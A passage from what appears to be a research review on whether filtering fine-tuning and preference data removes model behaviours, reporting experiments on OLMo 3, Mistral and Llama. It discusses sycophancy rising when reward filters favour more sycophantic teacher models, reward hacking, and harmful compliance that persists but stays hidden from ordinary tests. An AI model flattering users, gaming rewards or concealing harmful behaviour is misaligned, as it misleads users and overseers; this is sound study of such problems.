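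Researchers fine-tuned OLMo 3 on 25,000 ordinary examples and looked at seven behaviours, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. They removed the 10 or 25 percent of examples that each ranking method placed highest for a behaviour. For most of the behaviours, this reduced the behaviour no more than removing the same number of examples at random. Deleting every bold marker from the training data did not reduce the share of answers with bold text.

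Refusal was the exception, because filtering reduced it more than random removal did. Training on coding problems alone produced most of the other behaviours but did not increase refusal. Adding the highest-ranked examples to a set of coding problems brought refusal back. Rosser and Lee suggest that the model had already acquired most of the behaviours before fine-tuning, as part of a general assistant character that almost any chat data can bring out, whereas refusal depended on particular examples. A filter can therefore most easily remove a behaviour that developers usually want to keep, which makes the loss of refusals under a helpfulness score a more serious risk.

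Their explanation doesn't account for the habit of validating feelings, which fine-tuning also seemed to teach the model but filtering failed to remove. The fine-tuning was also light, so full training could give different results. On a test of whether answers were usable, the model passed only 49 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for the published version of OLMo 3.

Filtering has also had some success with preference data. In its developers' original work, the activation method that failed on sycophancy reduced another behaviour, complying with a request because of a distracting instruction, by 63 percent by dropping 30,000 examples. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* claims more broadly that the company can predict which behaviours DPO will strengthen or weaken ($R^2 = 0.9$) and trace each one to the data responsible. Such a prediction is compatible with the failures on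 sycophancy, because small effects in the same direction across thousands of pairs can have a predictable total even when no single pair stands out.

### Detectors and reward scores

The failed filters above used LLM judges, probes, gradients or a record of whether a model had opened a file, not a preference reward model. These detectors looked for one named behaviour, while a reward model scores general quality. Its score will therefore usually have a lower correlation with any one behaviour than a good detector's score does ($c$ in the calculation at the start of this section). The correlation can even have the wrong sign, as when top-scoring answers increase sycophancy. A reward filter that draws all its answers from one teacher should therefore fail at least as badly as these filters did.

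Selecting answers by score can reduce a behaviour that is visible in the answers. Fel and colleagues sampled answers to harmful requests, ranked them with a judge that scores harmfulness, and fine-tuned two models on the safest. Harmfulness fell from 0.70 to 0.27 in a Mistral model, but only from 0.71 to 0.66 in a Llama model that had previously been modified to stop refusing. When the researchers began the Mistral model's answers with words of compliance, harmfulness was 0.74 after training, compared with 0.81 before, so much of the behaviour had survived but did not appear in the ordinary test. The experiment had no baseline trained on randomly chosen answers, and the judge measured harm rather than general preference. Africa and Mani did use a preference reward model, and found that training on selected answers reduced reward hacking no more than training on unselected ones.

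When several models have written the answers, a reward filter can change the mix of teachers, which the detectors mostly did not. Suppose every pair contains one answer from a model that gives in to users 40 percent of the time and one from a model that does so 10 percent of the time. With random labels, the models behind the chosen and rejected answers have the same average rate, 25 percent. If the reward model prefers the first model's answer in 80 percent of pairs, the averages become 34 percent for chosen answers and 16 percent for rejected ones. By Blank and colleagues' formula, the student should then become more sycophantic, even if no answer in the data is sycophantic.

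Their results support this for an LLM judge. The other main part of OLMo 3's preference data came from 23 models, with GPT-4.1 choosing the winners, and sycophancy after training on it fitted the same relationship. Sycophancy rose by less than half as much as it did after training on the full dataset. Blank and colleagues suggest that it rose because larger models write better answers and are also more sycophantic. A reward model that gives good writing higher scores could have the same effect. Blank and colleagues recommend taking chosen and rejected answers from models with similar levels of sycophancy. If the dataset records which model wrote each answer, a developer can check whether filtering has changed the mix of teachers by counting how many answers from each one the filter keeps.
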